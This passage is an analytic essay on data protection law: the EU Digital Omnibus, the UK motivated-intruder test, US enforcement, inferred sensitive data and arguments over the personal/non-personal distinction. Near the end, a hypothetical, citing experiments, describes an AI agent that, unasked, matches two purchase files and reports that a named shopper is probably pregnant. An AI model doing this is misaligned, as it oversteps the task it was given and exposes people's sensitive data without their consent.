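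The member states had dropped the new definition of personal data from their working text by February 2026, and they left it out of the negotiating position their ambassadors approved on 21 October. Press accounts of the result differ. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the GDPR would keep its current definition. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes a "relative definition" backed by a new article on pseudonymisation. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that the definition only appears unchanged.

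These accounts can be reconciled. Article 4(1) would stay as it is, but a note from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, describes a new Article 29a that would move parts of Recitals 26 and 28 into the binding text, including the test of means reasonably likely to be used. Since *SRB*, the result of that test can already vary depending on who holds the data. The article would also require the EDPB to give an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people. This would give regulators much of the task that the Commission had wanted for itself.

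Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. According to Rudl, Germany's complaints included the lack of a prior impact assessment and details of the cookie rules.

Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament adopts a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. In July, Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers leading the work, opposes changing the definition. Because she and the member states agree, the Commission's version now looks unlikely to become law, though Parliament could still vote for something else.

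The Omnibus would also repeal Regulation 2018/1807, the EU's law on the free flow of non-personal data, and move its main rule into the Data Act. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise text from June, also mentions the repeal in its title. The regulation remains in force until the Omnibus becomes law. Repealing it wouldn't move the line between personal and non-personal data, because the Data Act uses the same definition.

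### The British "motivated intruder"

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's definition of personal data when it left the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explains the definition through an imaginary "motivated intruder" who starts with no prior knowledge but wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more. The intruder has no special equipment or specialist skills such as hacking, and doesn't commit crimes to get information.

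The motivated intruder test is easier to apply than the EDPB's list of possible attackers, because an organisation can ask someone to play the intruder and see what they find. The test assumes a motive, so an organisation can't argue that nobody would bother. But it can miss attackers whom the EDPB would include, such as a criminal with stolen data or a relative who already knows some of the facts. An organisation that holds data of interest to such people would need to test for them too.

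AI agents change how the British test applies, even though its wording stays the same. An ordinary intruder who might not have managed the Netflix attack in 2008 could now have an agent carry it out. A test in which someone only types names into a search engine no longer reflects what a competent person can do.

### American enforcement

US regulators have mostly asked whether a company took reasonable precautions and kept its promises. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, set conditions for treating data as outside its privacy framework. Those conditions, which resemble the ones California later put into law, include a contract that bars recipients from re-identifying anyone. Contracts are therefore part of the American definition of non-personal data, while the EDPB treats them as a supplement.

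The FTC can act when a company calls data anonymous and it isn't. It alleged that the antivirus company Avast promised users it would share their browsing data only in anonymous, aggregate form, while a subsidiary sold detailed browsing records, with a unique identifier for each browser, to more than 100 companies. In 2024 Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data for advertising. Buyers could follow one browser across sites and over time, so the records would also have failed the EDPB's test of isolation.

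This kind of enforcement depends heavily on what a company promised. If the company made no claim about anonymity, the FTC has to show that selling the data was unfair, which is harder than showing a statement was false.

### The bulk data rule

A US Justice Department national security rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to companies and people linked to those countries. It applies "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted".

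The rule applies based on how many people or devices the data covers, whether or not anyone can identify the people. It covers genetic data on more than 100 Americans, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, and health or financial data on more than 10,000 people. Companies may not sell such data to buyers in the listed countries. They may hire a supplier or employee with links to those countries only by meeting security requirements, which can include masking or encrypting the data. Anonymisation can therefore help make a transaction lawful, but the rule still applies.

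The US government reasoned that these countries already hold large datasets and can combine them with new ones, using advanced technology to re-identify people. To apply the EU test to a foreign intelligence agency, a hospital would have to guess what data the agency holds. Under the American rule, the hospital doesn't have to guess, because the agency is presumed to succeed in re-identifying people.

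Because of that assumption, the rule can block the transfer of a well-protected medical file that nobody could trace to a patient. It also covers only certain kinds of data and recipients, and gives the people in the file no right to see or delete their data. The same hospital could sell the same de-identified records to a company in Canada, as long as the contract barred the buyer from passing them on to any of the six countries.

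## How does the law treat sensitive facts that were inferred?

The law also distinguishes between ordinary and sensitive personal data. Article 9 of the GDPR lists the sensitive kinds, which it calls special categories: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. An organisation may not process such data unless an exception applies. For a shop or an app, that exception is usually the person's explicit consent. With ordinary data, a company can often rely on its contract with the customer or on its legitimate interests instead.

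Inference makes it hard to separate sensitive data from ordinary data. A supermarket that never asks customers about their health may still be able to work out from a customer's shopping that she is pregnant. If Article 9 of the GDPR covered only stated facts, the supermarket could avoid it by inferring the pregnancy instead of asking about it. But covering all data that might reveal a sensitive fact would leave little ordinary data.

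### Three EU rulings

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has read the law broadly. Its 2022 judgment in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, usually called *OT*, concerned the head of a Lithuanian environmental organisation who had not filed a declaration of his private interests. Lithuanian law would have put much of the declaration online, including the name of his spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but a reader could deduce from it whether he lived with a man or a woman.

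The Court held that publishing data from which others could deduce someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR could be read more narrowly, because it covers data "revealing" someone's religion or politics but data "concerning" their health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" seems to require a closer link between the data and the sensitive fact. The Court rejected this distinction, partly because the GDPR elsewhere defines health data as data that reveals a person's state of health.

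*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* extended this to browsing. Meta used cookies and embedded buttons to collect data on Facebook users' visits to other websites and linked the data to their accounts. According to the ruling, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), this counts as processing sensitive data if a site relates to one of the special categories and the processing can reveal such information about anyone. The law firm Fieldfisher's *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundekartellamt* adds that neither the company's purpose nor the accuracy of the information matters.

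The third case began when a competitor sued a German pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon. The medicines were available only from pharmacies but needed no prescription. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), known as *Lindenapotheke*, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a customer's name and address together with the medicines ordered are health data. The customer may be buying for somebody else, but a certain degree of probability that the medicines are for the customer is enough. Advocate General Szpunar had advised the Court that the orders were not health data (Fratini, 2024).

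In October 2026 Norway's data protection authority fined Xandr, an advertising company now owned by Microsoft, 92 million kroner (about €8.5 million) for unlawfully processing data about users of Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. The data included at least an advertising code, an IP address and the fact that the person used the app, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026). The authority held that this was data about sexual orientation, although it included no names and nobody had told Xandr their orientation. Xandr argued that it had only followed Grindr's instructions. It can still appeal, according to Rijo (2026), *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*.

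### From medicines to groceries

None of these cases concerned groceries, but their reasoning could apply to a grocery shop's receipts. If a probable inference is enough and the shop's purpose doesn't matter, the receipts may need the same protection as health data as soon as a model could infer illnesses from them, even if the shop never runs such a model.

Suppose a supermarket has 10,000 customers with loyalty cards, and 100 of them have coeliac disease, which means they can't eat gluten. Of those 100, 80 regularly buy gluten-free bread, and so do 400 of the other 9,900. Then

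share of regular buyers who have the disease = 80 / (80 + 400) ≈ 17 percent

The Court has not said how high the probability must be. A better model that also took into account that a customer had abruptly stopped buying ordinary bread and pasta might reach 60 percent from the same receipts. The legal status of the receipts could therefore change because of a better model, much as anonymous data can become personal when identification gets easier.

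The rulings can also be read more narrowly. In all three cases, it took only a short inference to get to the sensitive fact from a partner's name, a website on a sensitive subject or a medicine. *Lindenapotheke* refers to a medicine's "therapeutic indications or its uses", and a product like bread has no therapeutic indications. A court could treat purchases as sensitive only when the product points to a condition by itself, as a pregnancy test does. This rule would be easier to apply, though nothing in the rulings requires it. There is much less doubt that the data is sensitive once the supermarket calculates a pregnancy score and attaches it to a customer's account, because the score is itself information about her health.

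### What the Digital Omnibus would change

A leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus would have reversed these rulings. PYMNTS reported that the draft limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact and excluded anything obtained by comparison or deduction. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, gave the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' phones and notices that one employee regularly visits a health clinic at lunchtime. Under the draft, an illness inferred from those visits would have lost its special protection, and the company could have kept it on file for promotion decisions.

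The European Commission removed the change before publishing the bill in November 2025. The chair of the European Data Protection Board said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). The broad reading therefore stands, though a Verfassungsblog (2025) article on the leaked draft acknowledged that Article 9 is already hard to apply because AI can make almost any data relevant.

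The published bill contains a new exception for sensitive data that remains in AI training sets or models even though the developer doesn't need it. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft from February, would require the developer to try to keep such data out and to delete any it found. If deletion would mean re-engineering the model, the developer would instead have to stop the data from influencing the model's output or reaching anyone else. A company that trains a model to predict illness could not use the exception, because it needs the health data.

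The campaign network EDRi (2026) objects that the exception would weaken protection for both inferred and explicit sensitive data. The objection has some merit because, on the Court's broad reading, ordinary web text is full of data that reveals sensitive facts. The exception would therefore cover a great deal, and the developer would be the first to judge whether deletion takes too much effort. The member states kept the exception in their October position and added safeguards, according to White. Parliament may go further, since MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft by Parliament's negotiators would strengthen privacy protections.

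### American law looks at the inference itself

California's privacy statute expressly lists inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of a consumer. *Opinion No. 20-303*, by the state's attorney general and his deputy (Bonta and Lee, 2022), concludes that consumers can therefore demand to see these inferences, including those a business made internally.

The test has two conditions. The business must have drawn the inference from a kind of information on the statute's list, such as purchases, location or online activity, and must have used the inference to create a profile. A shop creates a profile if it labels a customer a "likely voter", but not if it works out her full postal code to deliver a parcel and then deletes it. The source of the underlying information doesn't matter, so a business must disclose an inference it drew from public records even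 though it need not disclose the records themselves.

Businesses had argued that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Bonta and Lee replied that consumers are entitled to the inference but not to the algorithm that produced it. A business can withhold an inference that is itself a trade secret, but it has to prove this and explain its refusal. The opinion doesn't bind courts, though they usually give such opinions weight.

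California also protects sensitive information, but consumers' right to limit its use doesn't apply if a business collects or processes it without the purpose of inferring characteristics about them. Grocery receipts can therefore stay ordinary data in California until someone uses them to build a health profile. In the EU, they may count as sensitive data if someone could infer health information from them, even if no one does.

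Colorado's rules include a category called "sensitive data inferences." IAPP's *Privacy by proxy* gives the example of deducing someone's religion from phone locations that show a visit to a mosque. A company must generally get consent for such an inference or delete it within hours.

Other states vary in how they treat inferences. TeachPrivacy's *Personal and sensitive data* finds that state laws increasingly count inferences as personal and sensitive data, but panellists quoted by StateScoop in July 2026 said that deletion rights and definitions of sensitive data often don't cover them. Minnesota's privacy act, in force since July 2025, lets people question the result of profiling that led to a significant decision about them, such as a refusal of credit. Connecticut extended its right of access to cover inferences in July 2026.

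### Solove's argument

The American privacy scholar Solove argued in October 2026 that inference undermines privacy law in two ways. First, most privacy laws rely on telling people what data a company collects and letting them agree or refuse. But a shopper who agrees to share her purchases of soap and lotion hasn't knowingly agreed to reveal a pregnancy, and no notice can list inferences nobody has discovered yet. He also argued that the category of sensitive data collapses, because ordinary facts can be combined to reveal sensitive ones. He concluded that the law faces problems whether or not it recognises inferences.

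The argument about consent works well against laws that depend on consent, but the GDPR depends on it less than Solove claims. He writes that the GDPR requires people to opt in, although consent is only one of six legal bases for processing ordinary data, and some duties apply whichever basis a company uses. Under purpose limitation, for example, a company must specify why it collects data and may not use the data for an incompatible purpose. A shop that records purchases only to handle refunds would struggle to justify a pregnancy score, whatever its customers understood. Purpose limitation is weaker when a company describes its purpose vaguely, for example as "personalisation". A regulator also has to discover the score before it can object.

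Impact assessments partly avoid the sorting problem. The GDPR requires one before any processing likely to create a high risk, and a company could use it to test what current models infer from its data. The main weakness is that companies assess themselves and rarely have to publish the result. Tech Policy Press's *AI, Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* recommends enforceable assessments, along with rules on what models are capable of inferring.

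Bans on particular uses are the best answer to his argument about sensitive data. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that use people's biometric data, such as their faces, to deduce their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation. It also bans AI that infers emotions from biometric data at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A regulator enforcing these bans has to decide what a system deduces from a photograph, not whether the photograph itself is sensitive. Lawmakers can list the forbidden conclusions without having to list all the data that might support them, which would be endless. However, these bans cover only biometric data, so they don't apply to inferences from grocery purchases. The EU also bans online platforms from targeting adverts by profiling people with special category data. That ban covers more kinds of data, but it relies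 on Article 9, so there is the same uncertainty about what counts.

Solove goes further in an earlier article, *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), which proposes regulating by harm and risk instead of by type of data. Someone must then establish the harm, which is difficult for inferences. *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026) points out that an American plaintiff must show a concrete injury, while an inference can affect what happens to people without any clear moment of damage. Someone who never sees a job advert, for example, has no such injury to prove in court. A law based on harm would therefore depend on regulators who can inspect companies before anyone has proved a loss.

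### What a person can demand

The table compares the main rights over an inference that a company has linked to a known person.

| Demand | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| See it | yes, with limits to protect others | yes, unless it is a trade secret |
| Correct it | if it is inaccurate | if it is inaccurate |
| Delete it | in some circumstances | doubtful |
| Stop its use | always for direct marketing; otherwise depends on the legal basis | can stop its sale and limit some uses of sensitive data |

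California's right to delete seems to leave out inferences because it covers information collected "from" the consumer. The right to know covers information collected "about" a consumer, and Bonta and Lee relied on that wording to conclude that it includes inferences.

Inferred facts are difficult to correct everywhere. Holder (2020), in *The Legal Status of Inferences*, observes that no organisation can be certain an inference is true. Suppose a shop estimates that each of 100 customers has a 60 percent chance of being pregnant, and 60 of them are. The estimate was accurate, but the other 40 have a misleading entry on their files. One of them could tell the shop that she isn't pregnant, but the shop could reply that it had recorded only a probability.

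The EU's Court of Justice has treated some assessments of people as their personal data, but not others. In *YS* (2014) it held that applicants for residence permits had no right to see an official's legal analysis of their cases, because the analysis wasn't personal data. In *Nowak* (2017) it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. *Nowak* is the better guide to a pregnancy score, because the score describes a person rather than the law.

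A 2025 ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, strengthened the right to an explanation. A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had been used to reach the result, and that a formula alone was not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

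### When the source was anonymous

These rights apply to the inference, but not to all the data behind it. When a bank rates a new applicant using patterns from anonymised loan records, she can ask for her rating because it is about her. She can't inspect the records, so she may never learn that they included hardly anyone in her situation. Past borrowers can't object to this use of their records either, because their rights over the data ended when the bank anonymised it.

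In California, an inference drawn only from de-identified or aggregate data might not meet the first condition of the attorney general's test. But if a company applied neighbourhood statistics to a customer's address, the resulting inference would probably meet it, because addresses are on the list.

The GDPR gives people no rights over an inference attached to a record that remains anonymous. For example, a company might infer that an unnamed patient in a research file has HIV. The GDPR doesn't apply to that inference as long as nobody is reasonably likely to identify the patient. If an AI agent later makes identification easy, the company will hold sensitive data about someone whose consent it never obtained and whom it may not know how to contact.

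### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) proposes requiring companies to justify "high-risk" inferences before using them. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation and are hard to verify because they are predictions or opinions. A company would have to show why the source data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose, and that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

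The proposal would make Target explain why it may use lotion purchases to predict a pregnancy, and why sending coupons is a good enough reason. Target would also have to disclose how often its pregnancy score is wrong, which it never did. For the loan applicant, the proposal could partly close the gap left by anonymous data, because the bank would have to defend the basis of its prediction even if the underlying records were anonymous.

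One objection is that "reasonable" is vague, so companies would write their own justifications and regulators would have to judge thousands of models. Another is that demanding accuracy could encourage companies to collect more data about everyone. The proposal can avoid this problem only if regulators take its first two requirements as seriously as the third, since an accurate pregnancy score may invade privacy more than an inaccurate one.

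Ohm (2021), in *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, a review of work by the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman, notes that inference can both cause harm and serve science, and that it is hard to prevent the harm while permitting the science. A hospital that predicts which patients will develop diabetes makes the same kind of inference as an insurer that wants to avoid them. Wachter and Mittelstadt's test can distinguish the two because it depends on the purpose of the inference, but it works only if the hospital doesn't later sell its predictions to the insurer.

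## Should the law keep the distinction between personal and non-personal data?

A patient in an anonymous research file has no data protection rights over that data, but gains them if a new AI agent makes her easy to identify. Lawyers disagree about whether a distinction that can change like this should still decide who gets protection. Some would keep it, some would widen or narrow what counts as personal data, and some would abandon the distinction or rely on it less.

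### Judging each holder separately

The EU's Court of Justice and the EDPB keep the distinction but apply it separately to each holder of the data, so the duties fall on whoever could in practice single someone out.

This approach also gives organisations a reason to anonymise. *Context Is Not a Loophole*, a commentary on the EDPB's draft guidelines, argues that if anonymising data did not reduce their legal obligations, organisations would keep detailed personal files in-house instead of producing safer versions for others to use. An overly broad law could therefore increase the use of personal data. This is plausible, but the commentary gives no evidence of how organisations behave.

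But a holder's answer about whether its data is personal may not stay correct. *Anonymisation After SRB*, from the same series, lists questions that the draft leaves open: how often a holder must reassess its data, who is responsible once the file has been passed on, and what happens if a breach elsewhere supplies the missing information.

These questions become more pressing as copies spread. Suppose ten organisations hold a file, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of acquiring a dataset or tool that would let it identify people. The chance that at least one of them can do so within five years is

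1 − 0.98^(10 × 5) ≈ 64 percent

Each organisation could truthfully have said at the start that its own risk was small. The 2 percent figure is invented. The calculation also assumes the risks are independent, but a better agent would increase all ten risks at once.

Under the commentary's proposal, the law would presume that data is anonymous for particular recipients and purposes if the organisation used recognised methods, tested the result, controlled access and had an independent audit. A regulator could still rebut the presumption. This would help a hospital that can't afford to investigate every possible attacker, but any list of recognised methods would become outdated. A list from 2023 might well have included masking names, which does little to stop current AI agents from identifying people.

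### A narrower definition

The European Commission's original Omnibus draft would have made data non-personal for any organisation that couldn't itself identify people, even if a later recipient could. The member states dropped this change, but the International Center for Law & Economics still argues for it in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026).

One argument for a test based on the data holder's own resources is legal certainty. A start-up knows its own staff, software and databases but can only guess at someone else's. A test it can carry out might protect people better in practice than a stricter one it can't.

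Barczentewicz also objects to the member states' wish to have the EDPB give the opinion on effective pseudonymisation. He says this would let a regulator define the limits of its own power. Companies would find such an opinion hard to challenge. When Meta sued over an earlier EDPB opinion, the EU's General Court dismissed the case because the opinion had no binding legal effect. Meta's appeal was still pending in June 2026.

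He has a point, but the Commission is not obviously a better judge. It both promotes and regulates the data economy, and its plan for Google's search data relies on contracts more heavily than the EDPB's draft would allow.

A more basic objection is that an organisation can pay to use tools it doesn't have. Purtova (2018), in *The law of everything*, doubted that the law should exempt a database whose owner is "just a few transactions away" from the tools to identify people. Her example was IBM's Watson, which companies could use for a fee. Her argument is much stronger now that AI agents can identify a forum user by name for a few dollars.

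The narrower definition would also help data brokers. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026), warns that much advertising data would formally become non-personal, leaving hostile states and scammers free to exploit it further down the chain of brokers. He reports that such data has already exposed American soldiers' movements during the Iran war.

Berjon doubts that the savings would justify a narrower definition of personal data. The Commission estimates that all its omnibus packages together, not just the digital one, would save less than €12 billion a year in administrative costs, or about 0.07 percent of the EU's GDP. But that figure leaves out the value of any research that a narrower definition would make easier, so it doesn't settle whether the change is justified.

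### A broader reading

The campaign groups noyb and EDRi want the definition of personal data to stay broad. *Context Is Not a Loophole* reports and criticises noyb's constitutional argument. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and noyb reads the broad definition in the 1995 data protection directive as the minimum the Charter guarantees. On that reading, lawmakers would have "very little room" to exempt coded records. The member states have since kept the existing definition, but noyb's *AI* (2026) still accuses them of creating "massive loopholes for AI".

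EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* makes a more practical argument. Data usually passes through many organisations. If each one classifies the same dataset for itself, one may have to follow the GDPR while the next does not, and they may have to reclassify the data every time they combine it or pass it on. Large companies can afford the lawyers for this more easily than small ones.

EDRi's criticism was aimed at the Commission's draft, but most of it also applies to the current law, because the Court already allows the same data to be personal for one holder and non-personal for another. To avoid the problem entirely, the law would have to treat data as personal for everyone as soon as anyone could link it to a person.

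Purtova warned that a broad definition of personal data could turn data protection into a "law of everything". She put more weight on the requirement that data relate to a person than on the growing ease of identifying people, which worries most critics. Even weather data might meet that requirement. On Stratumseind, a street of bars in the Dutch city of Eindhoven, a smart-city project collected weather data along with other sensor readings to help predict and prevent trouble. The rainfall data arguably relates to the people on the street, because the project used it to assess and influence their behaviour.

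She nevertheless opposed narrowing the definition, because she thought any data that can affect people should trigger some protection. She worried about how much the GDPR demands. A ban on theft can apply to everyone all the time because people only have to refrain from stealing, but the GDPR requires organisations to define a purpose, find a legal basis, keep the data accurate and be able to prove that they comply. She predicted that if these duties covered nearly all data, companies would buy certificates that gave the appearance of compliance, and regulators would enforce the law selectively.

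*Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the ‘Law of Everything’* (2023) replies that the concept of personal data is broad but not limitless. The EDPB's draft partly supports this, because it requires a concrete possibility of different treatment. That requirement would exclude most weather readings, though perhaps not those from Stratumseind.

The GDPR already scales some duties. It requires impact assessments only where the risk is high, and Article 11 excuses organisations from some requests if they can't tell which record belongs to the person asking. A broad definition is probably workable only if lawmakers extend this approach, so that the holder of a well-protected coded file must keep it secure but has few other duties. Purtova considered this option but thought it would be hard to decide where each level of duty should begin.

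### Regulating something other than the data

Ohm's *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010) argued that privacy law was wrong to trust anonymisation. Lawmakers had assumed that a company could delete a few identifiers and leave data that was both safe and useful, but people had been re-identified in AOL's search logs and the Netflix ratings. Ohm wrote that data can be "either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both" (quoted by the archival research project InterPARES Trust). He argued that adding items to the list of identifiers would not help, because researchers would keep finding new ones.

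That argument holds for detailed records but is weaker for large totals. A noisy count of a city's residents is useful and reveals almost nothing about any one of them. European law also accepts data as anonymous if the risk of identifying someone is insignificant.

Ohm wanted regulators to assess risk in context. They would consider how the holder handles the data, whether it publishes the data or shares it privately, how much data there is, who might want to re-identify people, and how trustworthy the recipients are. They would then weigh the risk against the benefits of letting the data circulate.

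Graef, Gellert and Husovec (2018), in *Towards a Holistic Regulatory Approach for the European Data Economy*, object to non-personal data as a category for different reasons. The EU was then preparing a law to help such data move freely, in the hope of encouraging innovation. They argue that datasets often mix personal and non-personal data, that the boundary between the two is too fluid to base a law on, and that there is no evidence that non-personal data matters more for innovation. They also expect companies to exploit the two sets of rules. Scania showed how this might work when it used privacy law to withhold vehicle numbers from repairers, although competition in the repair market depended on that data.

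Solove wants the law to focus on harm and risk, because it is hard to tell from the content of data what someone will do with it. A list of sugary purchases could help a charity plan a diabetes campaign or help an insurer avoid diabetics. Bambauer's essay *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law* compares this approach with safety law. Health, like privacy, is a fundamental right in Europe, but the law protects people from accidents by managing risk, without giving each person control over everything that might injure them.

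Some EU law already works this way. Since December 2012 insurers have not been allowed to charge men and women different premiums for new policies because of their sex. The ban applies whether the insurer learned a customer's sex from a form, a purchase history or a model.

Regulating use could also address harm to groups. Suppose anonymous phone data shows a crowd of refugees approaching a border, and the police close the crossing. This harms everyone in the crowd, although nobody has identified any of them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi compares them to sardines, because a fisherman casts his net for the shoal, not for a particular fish. *Group Privacy* (2017), which he edited with Linnet Taylor and Bart van der Sloot, argues that privacy law neglects such groups. Often the members don't know that an analyst has grouped them together.

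The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen concludes in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that individual control over data can't solve this problem, because data about one person is valuable largely for what it reveals about others. She wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are legitimate. Ben-Shahar also argues in *Why Fear Data* that data protection law is wrong to treat the problem as one of individual privacy.

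Replacing the distinction would create new uncertainty. A company can at least ask whether its file identifies anyone, but it may be unable to foresee the harm from a future use. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2021) argues that many privacy lawsuits should not require proof of harm, because harm is irrelevant to their purpose. Regulators would still need to judge which uses are dangerous before those uses hurt anyone, and somebody would have to represent people who don't know they have been grouped together.

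Purtova would prefer to replace the distinction with a duty on anyone who processes information automatically to assess its likely effect on people. This proposal is at least concrete, but a corner shop would need an assessment for its stock list, so the duty would have to be very light in simple cases.

### Rules that apply whatever the label

Lawmakers could instead keep the distinction and add a few rules that also cover non-personal data. The most direct is a ban on re-identification, which several places already have in some form.

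| Place | Who or what the ban covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | anyone who knowingly or recklessly re-identifies de-identified personal data without permission | in force since 2018 |
| Japan | businesses that handle anonymised data | in force since 2017 |
| California | de-identified patient records, with exceptions such as treatment and public health | in force since September 2020 |
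| EU | people who reuse certain protected data held by public bodies | in force since 2023 |
| EU | users of records from the European Health Data Space | mostly from March 2029 |
| Australia | government data, under a bill introduced in 2016 | never passed |

None of these bans appears to have led to a prominent prosecution. Ohm had expected a ban to be hard to enforce and rejected one because people can match records on their own computers without anyone noticing. Hosted agents might make enforcement slightly easier, since the provider may keep logs of the agents' searches, but a person who runs an open-weight model needn't keep such logs.

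A ban on re-identification can also deter researchers who look for weaknesses in a dataset's protection. Australia proposed making re-identification an offence in the same year that researchers re-identified people in its published medical records. British law has a defence for people who test a dataset's protection in the public interest, but they must report what they find within 72 hours.

Duties on those who release data are easier to enforce, because a regulator knows who they are. Existing examples are California's conditions for de-identified data and the American bulk data rule. There is no general duty to attack a file with current AI agents before publishing it. The EDPB's draft comes close, since organisations would be expected to test anonymised data and document the results, but it is only guidance.

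The newest of these rules limit particular inferences. The EU's AI Act limits some inferences from biometric data, and its Data Act limits some from machine data. Neither has much of an enforcement record yet. All such rules cover only the conduct lawmakers thought of, so each new kind of inference may need a new law.

### A purchase file and an agent

Suppose a supermarket removes the names and card numbers from a year of loyalty-card purchases, but keeps the original records. It sells the anonymised file to a data broker that cannot identify anyone in it. The broker resells the file to a market research firm, which also has a panel of named shoppers who have reported some of their purchases.

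The firm gives both files to an agent and asks which products predict higher spending. Nobody asks the agent to identify people, but it matches the files anyway, as agents often did in Ko and colleagues' experiments. It reports that a panel member called Clara is probably pregnant.

| Approach | Supermarket | Broker | Research firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each holder | has GDPR duties, including telling Clara who may receive her data | has GDPR duties if it is likely to sell to a buyer that can identify people | has GDPR duties, and needs Clara's explicit consent or another exception to use the inference |
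| Narrow the definition | same | owes Clara nothing | same |
| Read it broadly | same | has GDPR duties even if it never sells the file | same, even without the panel |
| Regulate harm and risk | must assess what buyers could do to customers | must make the same assessment | may not use the inference in harmful ways |
| Keep it and add rules | has GDPR duties, and must test the file with an agent before selling it | must restrict what the buyer does, whether or not the GDPR applies | has GDPR duties, must delete the match and may face a penalty for making it |

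On these facts, the three ways of defining personal data lead to different results only for the broker, because the supermarket and the research firm can both identify Clara. The dispute over the definition therefore matters most for intermediaries. It would also matter for the research firm if the firm had no panel and no other way to identify anyone, because only the broad reading would then give it GDPR duties.

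Even where the broker has duties, they may do little for Clara. If she asks it to delete her record, the broker can't tell which one is hers. She would have to describe her purchases in enough detail for the broker to find it, which would reveal who she is.

A re-identification ban might not cover what the agent did either. The firm never told it to match the files, and the British offence requires knowledge or recklessness. But published experiments show that agents match files unprompted, so a court might well consider it reckless to give an agent both files without telling it not to match them.

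Suppose the firm also trains a pregnancy model on the file and applies it to Dora, who has never shopped at the supermarket. Under any of the three definitions, she has rights over her own score but no say in whether the firm may build the model. A law based on harm or a ban on inferring pregnancy for marketing could restrict the model itself.

### The cost to medical research and public statistics

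Medical research could continue if the law treated most data as personal. The GDPR lets researchers reuse personal data more freely than other users can, keep it longer and, where national law allows, refuse some requests from the people it describes. But researchers using personal data face more contracts and delays, particularly when the data leaves Europe. *Science* reported in 2019 that Finland's health institute had stopped sending data to the US National Institutes of Health for a long-running diabetes project after the GDPR took effect.

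It can also make results less accurate if researchers have to ask for consent. Suppose that 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 surgical patients had a complication, a rate of 10 percent. If 40 percent of those patients agree to take part, compared with 70 percent of the other 9,000, the researchers will find

complication rate = 400 / (400 + 6,300) ≈ 6 percent

The operation then looks safer than it is. The agreement rates are invented. The GDPR does not always require consent for research, but national laws and ethics committees sometimes do.

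Weak protection also harms research. In June 2021 more than a million people in England opted out of sharing their health records for research and planning, after the government announced a new collection of patient data from family doctors. The government planned to replace direct identifiers with codes, but this evidently did not reassure them. People who opt out can distort results in the same way as people who refuse consent.

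A broad definition would do more harm to public statistics. If a census table counted as personal data for everyone, each newspaper or company that downloaded it would need a legal basis for using it, and the statistical office might have to recalculate the table whenever someone successfully objected. So even a broad definition needs an exception for aggregate data. That exception should depend on whether individual records can be reconstructed from a table, since this was possible with the 2010 US census tables even though they contained only totals.

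Statistical offices have long had confidentiality duties that limit what they can release, whether or not the GDPR counts the data as personal. EU law on official statistics protects companies as well as people, so an office can't publish a total that reveals one firm's sales.

Medical researchers can often work in a secure environment, where the host can handle much of the compliance and the data keeps its detail. That doesn't work for public statistics, which have to be open to everyone. Treating most data as personal would therefore be a problem mainly for open data, including medical datasets that anyone can now download.
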